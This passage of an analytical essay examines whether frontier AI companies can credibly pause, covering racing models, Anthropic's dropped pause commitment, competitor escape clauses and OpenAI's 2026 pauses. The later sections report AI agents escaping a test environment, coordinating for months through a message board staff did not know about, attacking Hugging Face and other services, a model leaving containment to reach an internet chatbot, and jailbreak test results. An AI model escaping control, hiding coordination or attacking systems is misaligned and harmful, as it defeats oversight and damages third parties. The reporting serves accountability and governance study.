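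Competing companies are also rarely equally advanced, and findings differ on how the one behind will behave. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models competing states, suggests that a laggard with low capability holds back from using a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. People may behave differently. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who fell behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. If executives respond the same way, a company that paused alone and then resumed from behind might take more risks than it did before the pause.

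A mutual pause is harder to trust when there are more rivals. If each of four rivals is 90% likely to keep its word, and they decide independently, the chance that all four do is only about 66%. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that above a critical number of firms, all of them race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for each. The two companies in the table that both continue, at −70 each, are in the same position.

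*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how the number of competing companies affects the pace of AI development and the risk of catastrophe. The model covers the period from AI that automates coding to AI that beats the best human experts. Gan assumes that three competing companies would each devote half their computing power to capabilities research, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. In the model, the share of computing power falls to 11% and the chance of catastrophe to 53% with two companies, and they rise to 95% and 81% with four. A company in the three-way race will accept another month's delay only if that lowers the sum of the monthly risks by at least 0.083. If a rule bound all three companies to the same pace, a reduction of 0.0025 would be enough to justify the month. Most of the difference between these two thresholds comes from the contest for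 commercial leadership, though Gan chose the strength of that contest to produce the assumed speed.

The harshest assumption in the two-company model is that a lone pauser wins nothing. A company that stops training still has products and customers. If it keeps a share k of the market and its rival takes the rest, the term V/2 in both conditions becomes (1/2 − k)V. With V at 100 and L at 200, a mutual pause holds if k is at least 30%, and a lone pause is worthwhile if k is above 40%. Applying Gan's formula for the contest to two companies gives one that arrives six months late a 39% chance of commercial leadership, and one that arrives a year late a 29% chance. So a fairly short pause might not be a prisoner's dilemma even with modest losses, though it would also reduce the risk by less than the model assumes.

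### Racing by cutting precautions

A company can also compete by keeping its pace and dropping safeguards. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) analyses rival teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that the AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster. Enmity measures how much a team minds losing. At 0, the team does not care who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

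The main result is that more teams, more enmity and more information usually raise the danger. If teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en, where e is enmity and n is the number of teams. When μ and enmity are both 1, the risk is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Halving the enmity between two teams reduces the risk to zero.

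If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the risk of disaster rises to 67% for two teams and 83% for five. The leader then takes precautions in proportion to its lead. At maximum enmity, a team that is 0.1 ahead of the next one chooses a safety level of 0.1, which means a 90% chance of disaster. But extra teams make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others.

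Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, qualify the result about information. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins, whereas Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for luck. In their model, making capabilities public is more dangerous than each side knowing only its own when small leads are decisive. Otherwise it is safer, because rivals that discover they are far apart compete less. Asking AI companies to publish how fast they are progressing could therefore backfire if the companies are nearly level and believe that whoever arrives first will win everything.

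### The pressures in 2026

Anthropic's commercial stakes are already very large. Fortune reported in November, citing a securities filing, that the company's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Quarterly growth had slowed from about 144% to 47%, and the company made an operating loss of $567 million. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites The Information's estimate that Anthropic signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August. The November filing reported about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is roughly 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate, so Anthropic's plans depend on continued rapid growth.

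A company that paused training would not lose revenue immediately, because it could keep selling its existing models and use the spare chips to serve more customers. It would start to lose customers when rivals released better models, which might not take long. Anthropic published system cards for new versions of Claude Mythos in September and November 2026. At that pace, a competitor that paused training for six months would face about three new versions.

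Plans to go public add to the pressure, since investors will pay more for a fast-growing company. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that Amodei's concern about AI is genuine but comes second to his commercial ambitions, because he "is not worried enough to delay going public". OpenAI did delay, saying it would not list its shares in 2026 while it continued its safety work, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). But delaying a listing is easier than pausing training, because it does not give competitors time to build a better product.

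The pressure to continue extends well beyond the companies. Axios reports that roughly 40% of the stock market is tied to expectations about AI. Politicians know that a long pause could therefore hurt many people who have never directly bought shares in an AI company.

Estimates of how far Chinese developers trail American ones vary. Axios describes Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as closing the gap. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) cites the AI Futures Project's estimate that the leading country is four to eight months ahead and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader halted. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that catching up would take six months. Both catch-up estimates apply to a pause by all American developers, and a company that paused alone would have less time.

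The US president has also refused to slow the industry down. In September 2026, after agreeing with President Xi Jinping to share information about AI dangers, Donald Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". He added that the country was leading China "by a lot" and would keep its lead, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). If the lead is that large, a pause would carry less risk of falling behind. Trump softened his tone in November, when Reuters reported that he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the country far behind China.

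A company can still stop, and OpenAI had paused its own training when Trump made the remark about brakes. But a company that pauses cannot count on the government to restrain its competitors.

### Would a lone pause make the world less safe?

In explaining why it gave up its old commitment, Anthropic argues that a lone pause could hurt everyone, not just the company that pauses. It reasons that the overall risk depends on all developers. If one stops to improve its safeguards while others carry on without strong ones, the developers with the weakest protections "would set the pace", and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

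In the two-company model, a lone pause lowers the risk from 20% to 15%. If Anthropic is right, the pause might instead raise it to, say, 22%. No loss, however large, would then justify pausing alone, because the pause would make the loss more likely. The pause would raise the risk only if the company's absence had little effect on how fast the others advance, its safety work depended on being at the frontier, and its rivals did not slow down in response.

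Gan's model gives a less pessimistic estimate of how much one company's pause would help. When one of the three companies almost stops capabilities research, the risk falls from 75% to 57%. This drop of 18 percentage points is large, though it is only 27% of the reduction from a common rule, which would bring the risk down to 6%. Most of the drop follows from the assumption that each company creates a third of the danger. Under that assumption, the risk would fall to about 61% even if the other two did not slow down at all. If most of the danger comes from whichever company first reaches a certain capability, stopping one of several nearly equal companies would help much less.

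A company that is clearly ahead can delay that moment by the length of its lead, which is consistent with Anthropic's remaining promise to delay in that case. If it stopped, the fastest remaining developer would set the pace. That developer would not necessarily be the least careful, and might have reasonably good safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Anthropic's most likely successors, both have safety frameworks. Anthropic's argument is strongest if developers are fast because their safeguards are weak, as in *Racing to the Precipice*.

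The claim about safety research gets stronger the longer a pause lasts. On the first day, the company still has its newest model, computing power and staff, and can move people from capabilities to safety. If Bostrom is right that researchers learn most in the first weeks or months with a human-level system, a short pause could improve the company's safety work. After a year, its researchers might have less money and be studying faults that newer models no longer have. Outside evaluators do useful research without building frontier models, even with limited access and computing power.

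Rivals' responses are the hardest part to predict. In Gan's model, the other two companies cut their research share from 50% to 35%, but they could speed up instead if the commercial prize were smaller relative to what they would keep anyway. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race, which suggests that restraint could make them less likely to. Participants in the AI race experiment based their choices on what their opponent had done earlier, but they were playing a simplified game without investors or contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

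At least one company has said it would follow another's lead. When Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access close to an employee's, Altman called it a "great idea" and said that OpenAI would do the same, ABC News reported. But giving evaluators desks and laptops is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping work, so this is weak evidence that OpenAI would match a pause.

Anthropic's argument is therefore persuasive against a long, unconditional pause by one of several nearly equal companies, but much weaker against a pause of a few weeks or months that ends if nobody follows. Buterin's objection that every competitor can think of itself as the good one also applies.

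### Pressure to stop

Some pressures favour stopping. In the two-company model with L at 200, a company would pause regardless of what its rival did if pausing brought it other benefits worth more than 40, or 40% of the market's value. These benefits might include keeping its best staff, avoiding lawsuits and protecting its reputation.

Staff probably have the most direct influence. Karpf notes that competitors offer top engineers eight- or nine-figure pay, so a company cannot easily replace people who leave over safety. According to ABC News, the industry leaders called for a slowdown in September 2026 after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about the dangers of AI. Yet resignations have not usually stopped the work. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* mentions safety researchers who left OpenAI in 2024 because they thought it was putting commercial deadlines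 ahead of safety, and OpenAI went on building stronger models. A company that paused could also lose the engineers who most want to work at the frontier. The employees who signed the petition asked the US government to support an international framework, which puts little pressure on any employer to stop first.

Customers could reward caution, but so far there is little sign that they do. Nick Reese, a former US homeland security official, told ABC News that people tolerate significant AI failures but not commercial airline crashes, and suggested that they should judge AI by the same standard as airlines. Business customers may care more about reliability, especially when AI agents have access to their systems. But if a company pauses, they can also switch to a rival with a better model, then switch back when that company catches up.

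Legal liability makes harm more expensive for the company that causes it. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported. Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former head of the US Federal Trade Commission, as saying the agency could do much more to hold AI companies liable. Lawsuits are better at deterring harms that a company can afford to pay for than a catastrophe that would bankrupt it or leave nobody to sue it. Still, fear of smaller claims may lead a company to fix faults that could later cause something worse.

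Reputation matters most after something has visibly gone wrong. According to Axios, Altman said that the attack on Hugging Face was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it forced OpenAI to pause training. A model that crosses a capability threshold inside a company without harming anyone does not embarrass the company in the same way, and customers and journalists may not know about it unless the company tells them.

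## Escape clauses and the revision of commitments

A company under this pressure can get out of its promise and still truthfully say that it followed its policy. It can write an escape clause into the promise that lets it relax its safeguards in certain circumstances, usually when a competitor has not matched them. It can also amend the promise before it reaches the trigger.

Outsiders can contest an escape clause more easily than an amendment. A company that uses a clause must claim that something has happened, such as a rival building a dangerous model without safeguards, and others can dispute the claim. An amendment needs only the approval of the company's board, and the company can justify it by saying the old rule was a mistake. Anthropic had an escape clause from 2023 until February 2026, when it removed its pause commitment by amendment rather than invoking the clause.

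### From an emergency exception to a competitor clause

In the first version of its policy, in September 2023, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build stronger models outran its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. It expected the requirements of its third safety level to become "difficult, binding constraints", perhaps within a year or two. To judge how much danger a model added, Anthropic would compare it with sources such as search engines. It ruled out comparisons with other companies' language models, which would have offered an obvious excuse, because they could start a race to the bottom.

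Under the narrow exception quoted by Williams and Freund, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if "a clearly bad actor" was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely soon, and AI could help stop it.

METR, which helped develop the idea of these policies, proposed a different exception in the same month. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) quotes its wording. A developer could continue if it believed that other companies' work posed an unacceptable risk and it had exhausted every other way of preventing that risk, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would then have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using the clause and that its own work was no longer safe. The clause was also meant to serve as a warning, since a company could use it only by admitting to an immediate danger.

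In October 2024, Anthropic replaced its emergency exception with a competitor clause. If another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic might lower its own required safeguards because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". In return, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and to invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government. The exception no longer required a bad actor or an imminent catastrophe. Unlike METR, Anthropic did not require trying other remedies first.

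Suppose a reputable rival was about to release a weakly safeguarded model that could help novices make biological weapons. Under the 2023 wording, Anthropic would probably have had to hold back its own equivalent model, because a careless competitor is not a clearly bad actor. Anthropic could have released that model under the 2024 wording, with less protection than its policy normally required.

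Anthropic put the competitor clause in a footnote to its rule on changing the policy, several paragraphs after the terms of the pause. It kept those terms in version 2.2, the last before the removal. If a model needed stronger safeguards than the company had, executives could first approve interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some answers or storing the weights on an isolated network. If interim measures were not enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model from use, or delete its weights if the problem was security. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until its security met the standard. Weak protection against misuse would not by itself stop training. Anthropic promised to run exercises to prepare for a pause, but thought the stronger restrictions "should rarely be necessary".

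### Requirements that changed before they applied

Anthropic had already amended some requirements shortly before they would have taken effect. In 2023, it promised to define the tests for its fourth safety level before it first trained a model that needed the third. It dropped that promise in March 2025, explaining that dangerous capabilities do not fall into neat levels, and activated the third level two months later.

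Anthropic also changed the security standard for the third level shortly before activating it in May 2025. On May 14, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard must protect against, meaning staff who have or can request access to the systems that handle model weights. According to its change log, the danger at this level came mainly from large numbers of people getting past a model's safeguards, which is more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft of the weights. Karnofsky writes that some people had thought the standard covered even technical employees with authorised access, which he says would have been unrealistic in the time available.

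Anthropic's reasons for both changes are defensible. But if a company rewrites a requirement weeks before it applies, nobody finds out whether the company would have paused development to meet it.

### The removal of the pause

Anthropic removed the pause commitment in version 3.0 of its policy, on February 24, 2026, after more than a year of internal discussion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quotes Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, who recalls that staff could see early discussion of something similar in January 2025. Karnofsky, one of Anthropic's main advisers on the policy, began pushing for the change the next month. He had therefore been arguing for a rewrite for three months when Anthropic described the policy, in May 2025, as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

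In its announcement, Anthropic blamed the change on a combination of three circumstances: ambiguous test results had weakened its public case that the risks were high, the political climate had turned against regulation, and it could not meet the requirements of its higher safety levels on its own. It could have defined those levels to be easy to meet, but said this would undermine the spirit of the policy. In the policy itself, Anthropic also argued that a pause by one developer alone could make the world less safe.

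According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would reach the higher thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect the weights from state-backed attackers by then without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting the models so much that the effect would be similar. He also felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he does not think the company made unreasonable decisions. He presents the rewrite as correcting a design flaw, but the flaw he describes is that the policy might soon require a long pause.

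Anthropic could instead have kept the commitment and used the competitor clause later. Karnofsky says this would not obviously have been wrong, but he thinks it would have left staff with two incompatible plans, one for achievable goals and one for whatever would make risk very low. He also doubts that using the clause would have alarmed anyone while the evidence of danger was ambiguous. Other developers would have learned only that a company can scrap a safety commitment once it becomes inconvenient, though they could learn the same thing from an amendment.

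### What replaced it

Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering its released models and any internal ones that add significant risk. In each report it must explain whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. If it concludes that the risk from the whole industry is high, and goes ahead partly because competitors' models are already dangerous, it must compare its safeguards with theirs and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The company still has to make some of the admissions that its old escape clause required.

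It also publishes a roadmap of nonbinding goals, including unusually ambitious security research and central records of its AI development, which AI would search for signs of trouble. The most demanding safeguards are now recommendations to the whole industry. One is security strong enough to stop leading states from stealing model weights. The old policy would have required this of Anthropic at its upper threshold for AI research.

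Whether non-binding goals will motivate Anthropic is uncertain. Karnofsky argues that the old policy worked mainly because everyone at the company knew its leaders had publicly backed a goal, so anyone who endangered it met resistance. He thinks embarrassment and poor performance reviews still give staff a strong incentive, though he concedes it is weaker than the threat of having to stop training new models. He also thinks realistic goals can motivate people more than goals far out of reach. Mowshowitz doubts that aspirational goals will be enough without a possible halt. Karnofsky's best evidence is Anthropic's classifiers against chemical and biological misuse, which required many teams to cooperate. But the company built them while its policy still threatened a halt, so they don't show what it will do without that threat.

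Anthropic's board still approves changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic has weakened its promise to publish a new version before it takes effect, and now promises only to publish it by the day it takes effect. The Trust has less say over the policy than over some decisions made under it. The Trust must approve a risk report that depends heavily on the danger from competitors, but Anthropic could remove that requirement after only consulting the Trust.

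### What still binds Anthropic

Version 3.4, the current policy, contains two promises to delay. Both apply only to a model that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. The table shows how the wording would apply in some plausible situations, all involving such a model unless otherwise noted.

| Situation | Must Anthropic delay? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model, and cannot show that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, until it can show this or no longer believes it has a significant lead | It is clearly ahead |
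| It is probably ahead, but a rival may have an equally strong unreleased model | No | It lacks clear evidence of a lead |
| Every rival at this level has strong safeguards, and Anthropic's are worse | Yes, until it matches them | All the relevant rivals are careful |
| Two rivals have strong safeguards and a third does not | No | One careless rival is enough to lift the duty |
| No developer can show that the risk is contained | No, unless Anthropic is clearly ahead | It has no safer rivals to match |
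| Its model could help experts design a new biological weapon, but cannot automate AI research | No, though it plans to extend its existing protections to this threat | Neither promise to delay covers the model |
| A rival has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | No, but it must make a significant effort to match it | Anthropic expressly does not promise to delay in this case |

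Anthropic's old policy required it to keep its safeguards unless it concluded that a rival was being dangerously careless, so it had to keep them if it could not tell. The current policy requires it to delay only if it has clear or strong evidence about its rivals, so it has no firm duty to delay when it is uncertain. It will often be uncertain, because competitors keep their best models and many of their safeguards secret.

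Neither promise seems to apply at the moment. Anthropic said in November 2026 that it had met the threshold, but OpenAI had already reported that agents were doing much of its work, so Anthropic would struggle to show that no competitor will soon reach the same level. It would also struggle to show that every such competitor can contain catastrophic risk, only months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

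Anthropic also says it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even in other cases. It can satisfy this by seriously discussing a pause and then continuing development. The company must explain in its risk reports how it decided whether to continue, so readers may learn something about that discussion, but it does not promise to describe the case for a pause.

The promise to match careful rivals could matter more if other companies copied it. If two developers both adopt it and both have strong safeguards, neither can let its own fall behind without having to delay, but if neither has strong safeguards, neither has to stop. As in the stag hunt described earlier, the promise helps to preserve safeguards already in place but gives neither company a reason to go first. Karnofsky himself calls both the benefits and the drawbacks of these provisions "pretty low", and sees them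 mainly as a signal of the company's intentions.

### Clauses at other companies

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its safeguards if a rival develops or releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. This clause is stricter than Anthropic's 2024 clause in several ways. OpenAI must confirm that this has happened, whereas Anthropic could act when a rival was merely on track to pass a threshold. OpenAI must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce it publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. But the last condition is easy to meet if the rival has almost no safeguards, and OpenAI itself decides whether the others are met.

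Google DeepMind gave itself a broader exception. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it said that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It could therefore decline to adopt them even if no rival had done anything dangerous.

Meta's threshold for stopping development includes a comparison with other models. In its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta undertook to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack if it could not reduce the risk. If a competitor's model already made the same attack possible, Meta's model would arguably not uniquely enable it, and the commitment to stop would not apply. This kind of escape is the hardest for outsiders to notice because Meta would have no exception to declare.

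### Was it a broken promise?

Few critics wanted Anthropic to stop work merely because it had once said it would. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, called the old policy unworkable and thought the company was right to abandon it, but he also thought people who break promises should be held to account. Mowshowitz takes much the same view. He thanks Anthropic for admitting in advance that it would not keep the commitment, but still holds that it broke promises people had relied on.

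The main evidence is what Anthropic's employees said. Habryka reports that on more than a dozen occasions they told him the policy bound the company, and that some said they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, once told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy. Hubinger now says he meant only that the policy set clear lines, not that Anthropic would never move them. Thomas concedes that Anthropic's early text and many employees' statements made the commitments seem much more ironclad than they were. He calls this poor judgement and includes himself in the criticism.

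Some outside supporters also took the possibility of a pause seriously. The 2023 essay *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* argued that Anthropic's policy reduced risk partly by "increasing the probability of a pause", but that voluntary policies could not replace regulation.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, accuses Anthropic of using the commitments to dismiss critics, recruit people who cared about safety, and argue for voluntary rules when governments were more willing to consider strict ones. Thomas accepts that the policy played some part in recruitment but rejects the point about regulation, saying the aim was to show that such rules worked so that governments could adopt them. The point about regulation would be the most serious if true, because a law could have bound Anthropic's competitors too, but nobody can say what governments would have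 done without the voluntary policies.

Karnofsky's defence is that Anthropic always had the right to revise the policy, and that he never saw a voluntary pause as one of its main goals. He hoped instead that such policies would spur companies to build safeguards and give regulators something to copy. He works for Anthropic and is married to its president, so he is not neutral, but his position has been fairly consistent: his 2024 primer recommended escape clauses, and Habryka agrees that Karnofsky was clear with him about this. Karnofsky also accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. In the LessWrong discussion of his post, he wrote that he had always expected a new kind of policy to change dramatically, and that he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who promised what to whom.

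The text of the 2023 policy supports the critics. Anthropic wrote in it that future updates would define higher safety levels and make "course corrections to existing levels and safety measures", which few readers would have taken to include removing the duty to pause. When it rewrote the policy in October 2024, the company said it was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic followed its own procedure in February 2026, and critics do not accuse it of training a model that the old version prohibited. But it withdrew an assurance that it had encouraged people to rely on, and most people would call that breaking a promise.

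Williams and Freund compare three options for Anthropic. It could have kept the commitment and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the commitment and used the escape clause, which would have given it a reason to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small even when it was not. Or it could have dropped the commitment and explained why. They prefer this last option because they think honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company will not keep. They were less troubled than other critics by Anthropic's decision to drop the commitment, partly because they already thought the company was unlikely to pause. Karnofsky doubts that any frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy.

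Their comparison is persuasive against keeping the old wording, but it omits the option of a smaller promise. Anthropic could have committed to a pause of fixed length, or to one that ended if no rival followed, as Irving later proposed. Williams and Freund suggest other unconditional promises it could have made, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals. Dropping the commitment also doesn't remove the incentive they describe, because Anthropic can still justify going ahead by arguing that doing so adds little to the existing risk. It now needs the approval of its board and the Trust to rely heavily on that argument, which is a real check, but it has as much reason as before to make the argument.

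Even a promise that a company will probably not keep can be useful if breaking it would hurt the company. Williams and Freund note that releasing a model that broke the old commitment would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps regulation. Anthropic has already drawn some of that scrutiny by changing the commitment before any such release. Jared Kaplan denied that the company was making "any kind of U-turn", but much of the press reported the change as a retreat. According to Mowshowitz, many people now expect the company to make some effort on safety, but nothing that would interfere much with its business plans.

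The change also makes Anthropic's remaining promises harder to believe. Mowshowitz objects when employees say the company is "committed" to something in the new policy, and thinks they should say it intends to do it. He has said he will publicly state that he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period at significant cost to itself.

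## The pauses and delays of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some of their work in the second half of 2026. OpenAI announced its first pause in August. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) noted that the company had never before paused any part of AI development over safety concerns. Later reports counted the pauses differently, partly because OpenAI had announced several overlapping measures together. The table lists each measure separately.

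| Measure | What set it off | What stopped | What went on | Length and end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, halt on running models, July | Attack on Hugging Face | Frontier models in research clusters that could execute code or reach the internet | Products and other research | Limited restart "fairly quickly", then job by job |
| OpenAI, training pause, summer | Mainly the same attack | Reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for release | Products and other research | Two weeks, while staff secured the research systems |
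| OpenAI, hold on its largest run | The attack and doubts about Astra | One very large reinforcement learning run | Smaller runs and tests | More than two weeks, ending August 28 under new requirements |
| OpenAI, limits on Astra, from August 7 | Possible Critical cyber capability | Astra work that fell short of stricter controls | Astra work that met them | Until each job met the controls |
| OpenAI, September stop | A model's escape onto the internet | Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models | Work outside those categories | 11 days, ending after new safeguards |
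| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in alignment tests | Release | Work on later models | Permanent for that model |
| Anthropic, pretraining delay | Precaution | Pretraining of the next model | Other research | At least six weeks |
| Anthropic, waiting period | Precaution | Use of a new frontier model to improve later ones | Other uses, and research with older models | 14 days for each model |

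### After the attack on Hugging Face

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had broken out of a controlled test environment. They also attacked four other services. OpenAI staff said in August that the agents had worked together for months beforehand, leaving notes on a message board that nobody at the company knew about.

OpenAI's first response was to stop running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. This probably interrupted training as well as testing, because in reinforcement learning a model has to attempt tasks to earn rewards. The company soon restored a more limited way to run code. Staff then reviewed the remaining jobs one at a time, letting some restart under the new controls and changing others first.

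OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. It announced this on August 18, so some reports date the pause to August. The Associated Press, in a report carried by AsiaOne, counted a July halt as the first of two in three months. Both dates refer to OpenAI's response to the same attack, so counting the July and August halts separately would count that response twice.

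OpenAI gave both the attack and Astra's possible Critical cyber capability as reasons for slowing down, but the dates suggest that the attack was the earlier reason. If the two-week pause was over by August 18, as OpenAI's wording implies, it began no later than August 4. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, says that the company reached its conclusion about Astra the night before. That conclusion may have prolonged the slowdown, but it can't have started it. OpenAI nevertheless told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Forlini.

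The hold on the largest run lasted longer. In the meantime, OpenAI used smaller runs to test its safeguards and look for evidence that its models were aligned. It restarted the large run on August 28 but was still holding back some small experimental runs on September 1, because each job needed a secure environment before it could resume and OpenAI could not move all of them at once.

OpenAI said that meeting the new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no figure. Experts told Fortune that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. For comparison, Anthropic's third-quarter revenue averaged about $15 million every two hours. The larger expense may be OpenAI's new monitoring, which will continue long after the pause. The company estimates that it adds about 20% to the computing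 power needed to run the monitored models.

### Astra and the Critical threshold

Astra is the clearest case so far of a written capability threshold affecting a company's development work. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires the company to have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development if a model reaches the Critical level, whether or not it plans to release the model. Forlini describes this as a commitment to pause development until the company works out further protections. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes a milder duty to slow development until the right safeguards are in place.

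On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It paused only the Astra work that did not yet meet its stricter controls, which included isolated test environments, limited network access and stronger protection for the model's weights. On August 18, some of Astra's training and evaluation met those controls, but a significant number of jobs were still paused. On September 1, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 27 days after the first announcement.

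In one respect, OpenAI did more than the framework strictly required, because it acted before it was sure that Astra had reached the threshold. Karnofsky had hoped developers would behave this way, and it shows that a company does not always carry on as before when a test result is ambiguous. But OpenAI could respond without much disruption, by stopping some jobs and moving others to safer systems. A duty to stop all work on its best model would have been much harder to meet.

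Whether OpenAI fully complied with the framework depends on how one reads the rule. If the rule is meant to ensure adequate safeguards during development, the company could reasonably continue any work that met its new controls. If development must stop at Critical until the safeguards exist, OpenAI only partly complied, because some work on Astra continued while it was still building them. The first reading fits the general rule better. The second is closer to the "halt further development" wording in the framework's self-improvement section and to what an outsider would expect from a company that had promised to pause.

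The formal designation also did not itself change the pace of work. OpenAI declared Astra Critical in the same post in which it declared the safeguards sufficient, so it never publicly held that the model was Critical and inadequately safeguarded. This doesn't necessarily mean OpenAI acted in bad faith, since it had begun strengthening the safeguards weeks earlier. But the company's leaders decide both whether a model is Critical and whether its safeguards are sufficient. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which the leaders can accept or reject, and a board committee oversees their decisions. A company with this arrangement can always delay designating a model Critical until it is ready to declare the safeguards sufficient.

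OpenAI did publish evidence for the second conclusion. In tests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's restrictions), Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test based on the Hugging Face attack, in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task. Without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra never did.

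Both improvements are large, but they have limits. Astra still failed to refuse 8.5% of the jailbreak attempts, which OpenAI's other filters had to catch. Models now often recognise tests, so a perfect score on a trap is weaker evidence than it once was. OpenAI limited the damage a mistake could do by initially giving only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities.

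The company also had commercial reasons to release the model quickly. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI saw selling AI for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue and a main priority for its new chief revenue officer. The ability that made Astra dangerous was therefore also a selling point. Restricting access to that ability reduced early sales, but far less than withholding the whole model would have.

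### The unfinished rewrite

By August, OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) explains that most of the framework dates from 2023, when many of the dangers in it were still theoretical. Updating such a document is reasonable, but the timing was awkward because OpenAI was rewriting its rules for Critical models just as it was applying them for the first time.

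The new rules have come out in pieces. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a full safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". The company was still working on a framework to turn these practices into rules. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out procedures for research, use by staff and public release. A model now needs a review before it moves from one of these stages to the next.

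OpenAI does not appear to have published a complete new Preparedness Framework by early December 2026. Its new procedures are in some ways stricter than the old framework, which said much less about the dangers of training. For example, OpenAI required GPT-6 Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it. But describing these procedures does not commit OpenAI to following them in the future. Until the new framework is finished, it is hard to say which work OpenAI would have to stop if its next model reached Critical in some other field, such as self-improvement.

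### The September stop

On September 20, an internal research model at OpenAI got out of a restricted training environment and contacted a chatbot on the internet while trying to answer a research question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) gives this date and links OpenAI's pause in training to the escape. A Reuters report, published by KSL as *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, dates the escape to September 2 but describes the same incident and pause, so its date is probably a mistake rather than evidence of a second escape.

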